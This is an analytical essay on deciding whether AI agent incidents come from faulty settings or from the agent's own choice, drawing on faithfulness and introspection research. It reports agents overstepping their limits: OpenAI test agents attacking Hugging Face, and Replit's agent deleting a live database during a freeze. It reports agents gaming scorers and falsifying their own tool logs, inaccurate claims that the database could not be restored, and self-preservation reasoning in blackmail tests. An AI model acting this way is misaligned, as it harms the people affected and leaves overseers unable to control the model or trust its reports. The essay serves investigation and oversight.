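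In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest.

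These rates are approximate. Young ran each version only once, so some answers may have changed by chance, although the settings used keep randomness low. The rates also depend on how the reasoning is classified. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence can depend heavily on the kind of influence. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent might therefore not mention a setting that helped it finish its task.

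The visible answer is a less complete record than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 87.5% of reasoning texts contained words acknowledging the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. The gap is large, although a keyword search can't show whether the model treated the hint as a reason or merely repeated it. Someone with only an agent's published posts would miss much of what was in its reasoning.

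A hint can also influence reasoning without appearing in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint it never mentioned. They gave the opening sentences to the same model without the hint and let it continue. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. A persona line such as "Don't stand down" could similarly make a model less likely to reconsider.

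Results from older models may not hold for newer ones. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a model card that reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well someone can detect relevant behaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

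In its safety overview, OpenAI adds that the evidence of Astra's ability to evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which the company told it to. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The warning therefore doesn't show that Astra's ordinary reasoning is deceptive. But if a setting doesn't appear in Astra's reasoning, that is weaker evidence that the setting had no effect than it would be for an earlier model.

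### Reasons that appear but make little difference

Reasoning can also contain a striking motive that had almost no effect. Macar and colleagues tested this in the blackmail scenario from Agentic Misalignment. For each of four models, they collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail. They then went back to just before each sentence and had the model write the rest again 100 times.

When the researchers removed an idea from a model's reasoning, the model often returned to it, so they kept removing it until it stopped coming back. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, but removing them completely barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

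In these models, the sentence about survival was closer to a justification added along the way, though an investigator who found it in a log might take it for a confession. The experiment doesn't show that the threat of shutdown was irrelevant, because the email announcing it was still in the prompt, and a model could respond to the threat without writing about survival. To test the threat itself, an investigator would have to change the email.

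Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar pattern in simple grid worlds. When they transferred the reasoning behind one decision into another and made the agent act, the action followed the transferred reasoning. But changes in the agent's reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action. The reasoning as a whole can therefore affect an action even when a particular statement in it does not.

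### Explanations requested afterwards

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the original model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

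normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack.

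But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, every predictor that read the explanation was wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it broke that principle and swerved into the men, so the principle could not have been the whole reason for its first answer.

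The models in this study gave their answer and explanation together, while the case was in their context. Someone who questions an agent the next day may get a worse explanation.

The model receives only what the harness puts into its prompt, which may not show that a timer started the session, that the harness cut off half of a rule file, or that a bug deleted the model's reasoning, as happened in Claude Code. If someone asks the model why it ignored a rule, "the platform has a length limit" and "I judged the rule irrelevant" are both plausible answers, and the model may have no record that favours either. This follows from how harnesses work, but the studies described here don't measure how often agents wrongly blame a platform.

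The earlier conversation may also be gone, and the model may then have to work from a summary or its own public posts, as an outsider would. If the operator has switched models, the model giving the explanation is not the one that acted. An agent can be very wrong about its circumstances, as MJ Rathbun was when it claimed that its own account had deployed it.

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who described participants confidently giving reasons that had not caused their choices.

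An agent's account of what it did also needs checking. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models requests that could be fulfilled only through forbidden tool calls. Even when the system prompt reminded the model to check authorisation first, there were 219 runs in which it made such a call and then refused the request in its final message. A model might, for example, fetch patient records and then decline to pass them on, and someone who read only the refusal would wrongly conclude that it had not accessed them.

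In *Lumen-bench* (2026), an AI judge examined 16,822 cases in which models had made substantive tool calls. It found a harmful action alongside a refusal or an ethical objection in 8.57% of all cases, and in 137 of 272 for Llama-4-Scout. An investigator should therefore use the tool log to establish what the agent did, and the agent's words only as evidence of why it did it.

### What models know about themselves

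Some experiments show self-knowledge in models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure" without having been trained to describe itself. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted a pattern representing a concept into the internal activity of Claude models, and the models sometimes detected the change.

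In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer a simpler explanation: a model may detect that something is unusual without recognising that someone has altered its internal activity. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models frequently misidentified this as tampering, even when told to distinguish the two. This supports the explanation, although the researchers couldn't test the Claude models used in the original study.

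This dispute has limited relevance to attribution. Even if a model could report its internal activity perfectly, the report would not show how often a timer runs or what text the harness removed, because both happen outside the model. An operator can describe the settings to the agent, but the agent's answers about them would then be only as accurate as that description.

### Answers to hypothetical questions

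It is tempting to ask a copy of the model what it would do in the circumstances of the incident. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answer may not predict what the model does inside a harness, because the two situations differ in four ways:

- **Inputs:** A question states the important facts briefly, while an agent has to find them among a great deal of irrelevant material.
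- **Outputs:** A question often offers a few set answers, while an agent can combine many tool calls.
- **Interaction:** A question usually needs one response, while an agent keeps acting on the results of earlier steps.
- **Internal processing:** A harness can prompt the model to plan and supply it with memories.

In their example, a model is told that it will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. A real agent might instead receive messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, along with a cheerful email about a software upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement, and nobody would suggest making a copy.

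They also identify two assumptions behind such questions. The first is that the model knows how it would behave, though its original training data can't contain a record of its conduct because the model did not yet exist. The second is that it would report this accurately, though it may tailor its answer to please the questioner or play a character.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's evidence includes studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. In one, described by Cartagena and Teixeira, a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours that the model had refused in chat. But people had reworded the requests for the agent, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that the question is still open. Their argument is a reason to check questionnaire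 answers against an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that every answer is wrong.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) checked such answers directly by comparing models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour in nine tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when someone disagrees. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean a perfect linear match across situations, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

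| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
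| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general. Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. Models working from a general description predicted that they would behave harmfully about 15 percentage points less often than a generic agent would. In the agent tests, the models saw only the opening situation, so some of their errors may reflect the difficulty of predicting a long task.

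Models also have trouble reporting their everyday habits. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed 18 models on 86 tasks such as planning and giving advice. They used 23 measures, including when the models asked the user questions. The models' descriptions of themselves matched their most common behaviour on only about half of these measures.

An agent's promise can be equally uninformative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models strongly committed to complying with a policy in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the models made this promise in every run, including those where they broke the policy, it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and could not identify which runs would go wrong.

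Mayne and colleagues found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves, but those models explained a specific decision, and the researchers tested the explanations on very similar cases. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates of behaviour across many situations, so the two sets of results may not conflict. An investigator will probably learn more by asking a model about one recorded act, with the record available, than by asking what kind of agent it is.

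### Testing a stated reason

A stated reason becomes useful when it predicts what would happen without it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this principle. If a model claims that a certain change to the input would reverse its decision, making the change should reverse the decision. For an agent, whose acts vary between runs, the investigator has to compare rates:

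1. Copy the reason exactly, and record when the agent gave it and what it could see at the time.
2. Turn it into a prediction, such as "with current sales figures, the agent would send the newsletter".
3. Restore the agent to a point before it began reasoning about the act, and rerun it unchanged to get a baseline.
4. Remove or reverse the reason everywhere it appears, including in memory files, and rerun the agent the same number of times.
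5. Run a placebo version too, with an irrelevant change, and compare the rates.

The first step is easy to get wrong. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that the measured mismatch between agents' stated decisions and their acts varied about tenfold depending on how the decision was extracted from the text. Having two people extract the reason independently helps. The third step matters because an agent tends to follow reasoning already in place, as Okcu and colleagues found. If the old reasoning stayed in the record, the agent might repeat the act whatever else had changed.

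In an invented case, an operator tells an agent to send a newsletter, and the agent holds it back. Beforehand, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the sales figures were three weeks old. When asked the next day, it blamed the platform's limit on bulk email. It never mentioned the line "If in doubt, wait" in the operator's rule file. The investigator runs each version of the case 100 times.

| Version | Newsletters held back |
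|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 |
| Current sales figures | 21 |
| Prompt states that no email limit applies | 60 |
| "If in doubt, wait" removed | 24 |
| Current figures, and "If in doubt, wait" removed | 17 |
| An irrelevant rule removed | 64 |

The agent's written reasoning passes the test, because updating the figures lowers the rate by 41 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12. Its later explanation fails, because ruling out an email limit changes the rate by only 2 points, with a margin of error of 14. The tool log supports the second result, since the agent in the original incident never tried to send the newsletter and so could not have run into a limit.

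The reasoning was incomplete, though. Updating the figures lowers the rate by 41 points with the rule in place, but by only 7 without it. The interaction is 34 points, with a margin of 17. The agent held the newsletter back mainly because the figures were old and it had an instruction to wait when in doubt. Holding it back still meets the definition of an agent choice, because the rule left the agent to judge whether there was doubt and its decision depended on a relevant fact. But the operator also contributed by writing the rule.

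A reason can fail this test and still have influenced the agent. If the newsletter had also contained a customer's private address, either problem might have been enough to stop the agent, and correcting only one would have changed little. The investigator should then try correcting each problem on its own, and then both together.

To test whether writing a particular sentence mattered, the investigator can also remove it from the reasoning instead of changing the situation, as Macar and colleagues did. The model should generate the replacement itself, because sentences the researchers wrote by hand had effects close to zero, while suitable ones from the model's own reruns had much larger effects.

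### When reasoning deserves more weight

When nobody can rerun the agent, the investigator has to judge its reasoning as it stands. The reasoning deserves more weight if it names a specific option the agent considered and rejected. Suppose the newsletter agent wrote, "I could ask Priya to check the figures, but her calendar shows she is away until Monday", and the tool log shows it had just opened her calendar. This is good evidence that the agent had noticed an alternative, and it gives a precise prediction to test later. A general remark such as "I should be careful" is weaker evidence because it could accompany almost any act.

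A plan also deserves more weight if the agent then carried it out step by step, since planning sentences had more effect in the blackmail experiment than statements of motive. An unflattering admission deserves more weight too, because models tend to describe themselves favourably. A reason given in several independent runs is better evidence than one given once, although the agent could simply be in the habit of giving that justification.

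Omissions from an agent's reasoning deserve the least weight as evidence. The agent's persona file may have shaped an action even if the reasoning never mentions it, so the investigator needs to compare runs with and without the file.

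## When a faulty setting gave the opportunity and the agent took it

In many serious incidents, a bad setting and a selection by the agent were both necessary. Someone set a limit badly or left it off, and the agent used the gap for something nobody had asked it to do. One person can then blame the settings and another the agent, and both can be right. The chance of such an incident is a product:

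P(act) = P(opportunity) × P(act, given the opportunity)

If either factor were zero, nothing would happen, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage each one caused. But an investigator should still estimate them separately. Closing a gap in the settings makes the opportunity rarer, while retraining the model or rewriting its instructions makes it less likely to take the opportunity. Four questions help:

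1. Did the setting make the act possible?
2. Did any instruction call for it?
3. Did the agent have evidence that it was out of bounds?
4. Did other agents in the same setting refrain?

The case that the agent chose the act is strongest when the setting only made the act possible, no instruction called for it, the agent had noticed that the act was out of bounds, and similar agents did not do it.

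### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's summary mentions both parts of the cause, that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" and that they took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

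The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a target program through one particular flaw. To prove success, the model must retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which should have had no contact with one another or with the internet. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in an internal service the agents shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, mostly to look for a way of cheating that would work for all of them. On 11 July, the search turned into an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents.

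### What the settings made possible

The opportunity had several parts, which OpenAI describes in the technical report it published on the same day as METR's.

| Condition | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Some tasks had no valid solution | A reason to look for another way to pass |
| All the agents shared an internal service | A way to exchange messages |
| Some agents had very large budgets | Days in which to explore |
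| OpenAI had left its production safeguards off | Nothing to block or review risky actions |
| The shared service had undiscovered flaws | A possible route to the internet |

The agents could post messages with the ordinary permissions OpenAI had given them, but they had to defeat a control to reach the internet. "Misconfiguration" is therefore a fair word for the message channel, but it understates how they reached the internet.

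Impossible tasks were strongly linked to use of the board. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others. Time may explain some of this, since an agent that can't finish a task keeps running and has longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with higher reasoning effort took part more often.

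An unsolved task may still be possible, and a model may pass a task that cannot be solved as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets, or at least 269 tasks, cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 198 tasks nobody had solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some impossible tasks by an unintended route, which OpenAI's version of the test did not check for.

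OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. Its agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by agents brought the service down, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. Either way, the opportunity on 8 July was not a complete surprise to the company. This matters more for judging OpenAI's responsibility than for explaining what the agents did.

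### What the agents had been told

OpenAI did not instruct the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions were to use only the intended flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail the task. But the task itself was to break into something, so the agents were choosing between a target OpenAI had authorised and one it hadn't, rather than between hacking and ordinary work.

Agents on the board also received orders from other agents. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (METR's notation for a redacted name), sent hundreds of assignments. METR notes that agents may have treated such messages as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate in some settings. An AI classifier checked the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour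 among their reasons. Orders therefore seem to explain only part of the participation.

The behaviour also came partly from training. OpenAI reviewed the training of the internal research model that did most of the attacking, and found that it had been rewarded for acting outside its permitted bounds. In one exercise, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface did not allow this. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Such behaviour became more common during one training run that contributed to the model. The model had also trained during the weeks when earlier agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

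Faulty settings may therefore have contributed both during training, by helping to form a disposition to search for ways around obstacles, and during the test, by giving the model a chance to act on it. An investigator who looked only at the settings in force in July would miss the contribution during training. The evidence for that contribution comes only from OpenAI, because METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

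### Did the agents know it was out of bounds?

In July, an early report in Fortune (2026) about Hugging Face's own investigation suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write that investigation, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Hugging Face looked at what the agents did to its systems, whereas METR could also read the agents' reasoning. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and no case of an agent concluding that the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Carreira may still be right that the agents meant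 no damage, because an agent can know that a system is off limits and still take care not to break it.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and could make deceptive conduct sound innocent. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is more credible because it goes against this bias, while the finding that they rarely tried to hide from people is less credible.

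#### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and mistakenly believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented that check. According to METR, the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

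Much of the attack therefore consisted of looking for a way around a check that did not exist. The table lists five of the seven motives that the classifier found among the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
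| Gaining wider access to systems and accounts | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on their wanting to steal solutions. The classifier labelled about 60% of the agents as primarily interested in the scorer and about 30% as primarily interested in solutions or records, but METR had no time to inspect these labels closely and thinks the two motives often overlapped. The table also records what agents wrote, which can include reasons that had little effect on what they did.

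How to prevent such an attack depends on what the agents wanted. If they had wanted only the answers, taking those off Hugging Face would have removed the reason to attack. If they wanted to understand the scorer, an accurate description of the scoring might have done more to prevent the attack, though it could also have led them to submit the flags and cheat quietly.

The agents were wrong about how OpenAI would mark them, but the attack could still have been an agent choice. An agent can act on a false belief and still be acting for a reason, and one that would have stopped on learning the truth was responding to a reason. Many of the agents also knew that Hugging Face was off limits.

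### What the split between joiners and the rest can show

The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents an investigator counts. METR's data don't support reading "700 of 1,200" as 700 agents that chose to attack and 500 that refused.

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All the agents OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | At most 3.5%, if there were at least 20,000 |
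| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, so the top row is weak evidence of what an agent would do with the opportunity. The bottom row is the most useful, because those agents were clearly present when the attack began. Over 90% of those 533 agents joined, which is at least 480, so at most 53 stayed out. That means about 450 of the 500 agents that never joined were outside this group. Many had probably stopped running before the attack, since agents that discovered the board during the attack usually joined quickly.

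The attack's activity fell sharply early on 12 July because many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, so the end of the attack is not good evidence of restraint either.

The 90% also doesn't show how often an agent acting alone would attack Hugging Face. The agents read one another's messages, and some gave other agents' participation as a reason for their own. Because the runs weren't independent, the attack is statistically closer to one large run than to 533 small ones, and the usual margin of error for 533 runs would be meaningless.

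#### The agents that held back

At least one agent saw what another was doing to Hugging Face, called it malicious and refused to join in. Its refusal shows that the settings didn't force every agent on the board to take part, but it doesn't explain why others did, because each agent had a different task, remaining budget and set of messages in its context.

Partial restraint is more informative because it shows that these agents could recognise a limit and act on it, which makes it harder to attribute the rest of their conduct to the settings alone. One agent found that it could shut down or delete some of Hugging Face's machines, and held off for ethical reasons while continuing the attack. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A third agent, which had made two of the main advances in the attack, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating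 a person to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied.

Agents also weighed risks. One had prepared an experiment that, once it submitted its own work, would have told the other agents more about the scorer. It estimated that the experiment had a substantial chance of spoiling its own result and little chance of helping, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting. The removal depended on the agent's reasons, as an agent choice must, although nobody reran the case with different odds to test this.

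METR's search found only three to six agents that considered telling a person about the attack, and none that told anyone. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One noted that there was no user to notify. The lack of reports was partly due to the settings, which provided no obvious way to make one, but the agents could still have stayed out of the attack.

#### Two models on the same board

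By a rough calculation from METR's figures, about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A search for transcripts that mentioned the board returned 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers ran the research model and 5% ran Sol, which would be about 665 and 35 out of 700 attackers.

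This calculation fits OpenAI's description of the research model as unusually persistent. But it combines rounded figures, and the gap could be due to timing if more of the Sol agents had stopped before 11 July. A fair comparison would count only agents that were running when the attack began.

Anyone who repeats the analysis should also check the tool logs for tampering. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made the log show a false result for some of their own commands. The cases METR found were only small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones. When an agent had both a reason and the means to alter its log, an investigator needs a record the agent couldn't reach, such as the one kept by the system it attacked.

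### How much the missing safeguards mattered

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production harness and system prompt could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold compared with the lighter prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI also reports that its auto-review system, in which another model checks risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined.

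The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence that the settings affected more than the opportunity, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The report names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. The test may also have used a different model from the one that led the attack, because OpenAI shut that model down on 25 July and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it.

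Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the settings were the whole cause. A system prompt that tells an agent to stay within bounds changes its behaviour only if the model responds to such instructions. The result suggests that the model could have behaved differently, and that OpenAI had an easy way to make this more likely.

A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds when agents can recruit one another. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of starting an attack, and better settings reduce this to 0.01%. Among 20,000 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one starts an attack is:

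1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

If hundreds of other agents then join in, the safer setting will have prevented few incidents. Properly isolating the agents would instead have lowered the chance that one agent's idea spreads to the rest.

### Agents that may think the target is simulated

OpenAI's incident was one of many. The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

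The word "misconfigured" describes the opportunity the agents had, but to judge what they did with it, an investigator also needs to know what they believed about their targets. Evaluators often build imitation companies and networks for a model to attack, and an agent in such a test may have good reason to think that everything it can reach is part of the exercise.

| What the agent was told | What it noticed | What a breach would suggest |
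|---|---|---|
| Everything within reach is simulated | Nothing to the contrary | A mistake that the instructions and settings produced |
| Everything within reach is simulated | Signs that the target was real | A possible agent choice to continue despite the evidence |
| Only one named target is allowed | Any other target | An act out of bounds, whether or not the target was real |
| Nothing about simulation or limits | Unclear signs | Too little to tell without the agent's reasoning |

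The Hugging Face attack belongs in the third row. The agents had an authorised target, and at least one described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach". The second row is the hardest to judge, because a model may notice a real company's name and decide the evaluators put it there for realism. Models also sometimes suspect they are being tested without being told, as the Claude 4.5 models did in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments on unsanctioned behaviour.

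An investigator can test whether this belief mattered by running the agent several times in a sealed copy of the environment. In separate runs, the investigator would tell the agent that the targets are simulated, tell it nothing about them, or warn it that some might be real. If the agent attacks when told the targets are simulated but not when warned, its belief about them made the difference. If it attacks equally often in all three conditions, that belief does little to explain the attacks.

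### Comparing models in the same setting

Giving two models the same faulty setting is a cleaner way to answer the fourth question, whether others refrained. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests of July 2026 come close to this. They recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Without the number of runs for each model, the counts of 17 and two are weak evidence that Mythos is far more likely to take an opportunity. This table assumes that the 122 runs involved only these two models and that each action came from a separate run.

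| Hypothetical division of the 122 runs | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 61 each | 28% | 3% |
| 90 Mythos, 32 Sol | 19% | 6% |
| 109 Mythos, 13 Sol | 16% | 15% |

If the runs were divided evenly between the two models, one model would have acted about eight times as often as the other, and the setting alone could hardly explain that difference. The two would have acted at the same rate if the more active model had 109 runs and the other had 13. Several unsanctioned actions in one run would also inflate a model's count, so an investigator should count the runs with at least one such action.

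Even a clear difference between models would need checking against how often each had the opportunity. A more capable model might reach a faulty part of the environment in most of its runs, and a weaker one in hardly any. The weaker model would then look restrained only because it had rarely found the fault. A fair comparison would include only runs in which the agent reached the fault and could have exploited it.

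### Replit's deleted database

The same two causes can combine in an ordinary product, without any test or attack. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without permission. During the freeze, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

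The four questions separate the platform's part from the agent's more clearly in this case than in the Hugging Face attack. Replit's setup made the deletion possible by letting the agent work directly on live data. No known instruction called for the deletion, and Lemkin had explicitly ruled it out in instructions the agent had received. The last question has no good answer because nobody has published a count of agents that obeyed a freeze on a live database, so the deletion could reflect a common tendency or a rare lapse.

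The freeze was only a message in a conversation, so the agent could still delete data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode where users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Both measures reduce the agent's opportunity to do damage, and would work even if the model remained just as likely to ignore a freeze.

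The agent also told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. He tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The agent may not have known what backups Replit kept, so its claim is weak evidence that it was trying to hide the damage. Anyone in Lemkin's position should first stop the agent, because further changes could overwrite the data and the record of what happened. They should then ask the platform about backups before accepting such a claim.

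## From cause to responsibility

Finding the cause of an act does not settle who should be held responsible for the harm. Even if an agent chose to publish an attack, other people trained the model, released the platform and put the agent online. If the act followed from a default, one party set that default and another left it unchanged.

Mark, a reader of Shambaugh's blog, compared MJ Rathbun's operator to someone who pulls a trigger without looking and then denies fault for whatever the bullet hits. Another reader, Criticas, thought the operator's conduct was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The causes differ, because the monkey fires the gun in Criticas's version, but the person bears some responsibility in both.

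How much each factor contributed to an outcome doesn't determine how the blame should be divided. If two guards each forget to check the same gate, neither is less careless because the other forgot too. So if 17 points of misbehaviour in an experiment are attributed to the settings and 15 to the model, it doesn't follow that the blame divides 17 to 15.

### Four tests for each party

| Test | Question | Where to look |
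|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Could the party have expected an act of this kind? | Earlier incidents, published experiments, its own warnings |
| Prevention | Did it have a workable way to stop the act or make it less likely? | Settings it controlled, the cost of a safeguard, the time available |
| Knowledge | What did it actually know, and when? | Alerts, chat messages, reports from the agent |
| Undertaking | What had it promised or taken on? | Contracts, documentation, the rules of the place where the agent acted |

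Whether someone could have foreseen an act depends on how an investigator describes it. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would attack Scott Shambaugh on 11 February. But an operator who gives an agent a combative persona file and lets it answer critics without review can expect it to publish something hostile eventually. The description should be specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Something might go wrong" is too vague, because every party could foresee that.

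People can prevent an agent's action only if they have a real opportunity to intervene. An operator can read five draft posts a day, but an employee who must approve 2,000 tool calls in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each, so the approval button gives that person little control.

The agent, MJ Rathbun, argued that its operator had little control. In a GitHub comment quoted by Shambaugh, it wrote that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, and asked what an operator can do "beyond adding a system prompt note". The operator could have required approval for posts, withdrawn the agent's access to its accounts or switched it off, and eventually did switch it off. The agent also claimed that a boss who objects only afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. The reverse is more plausible, since urging restraint is a precaution.

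Knowledge, unlike foresight, concerns what a party had learned. Before the attack on Hugging Face began, for instance, OpenAI's staff knew that test agents were exchanging messages. A party that learns of an act too late to prevent it is still responsible for what it does next.

Two parties with the same foresight may have taken on different duties. A company that sells a "supervised" agent has promised supervision, while a volunteer who publishes free code with a warning has promised much less. People can also take on duties by choosing where to send an agent. Matplotlib required that a human understand each contribution, so anyone who set an agent to work there had reason to make sure someone did.

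### Who answers for a default

The party that set a default and the party that kept it can each blame the other. The one that kept it has a partial excuse, because research shows that people often leave defaults unchanged even when the stakes are high.

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. About 86% of these employees took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up themselves. Many also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and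 found a considerable average effect, though its size varied widely.

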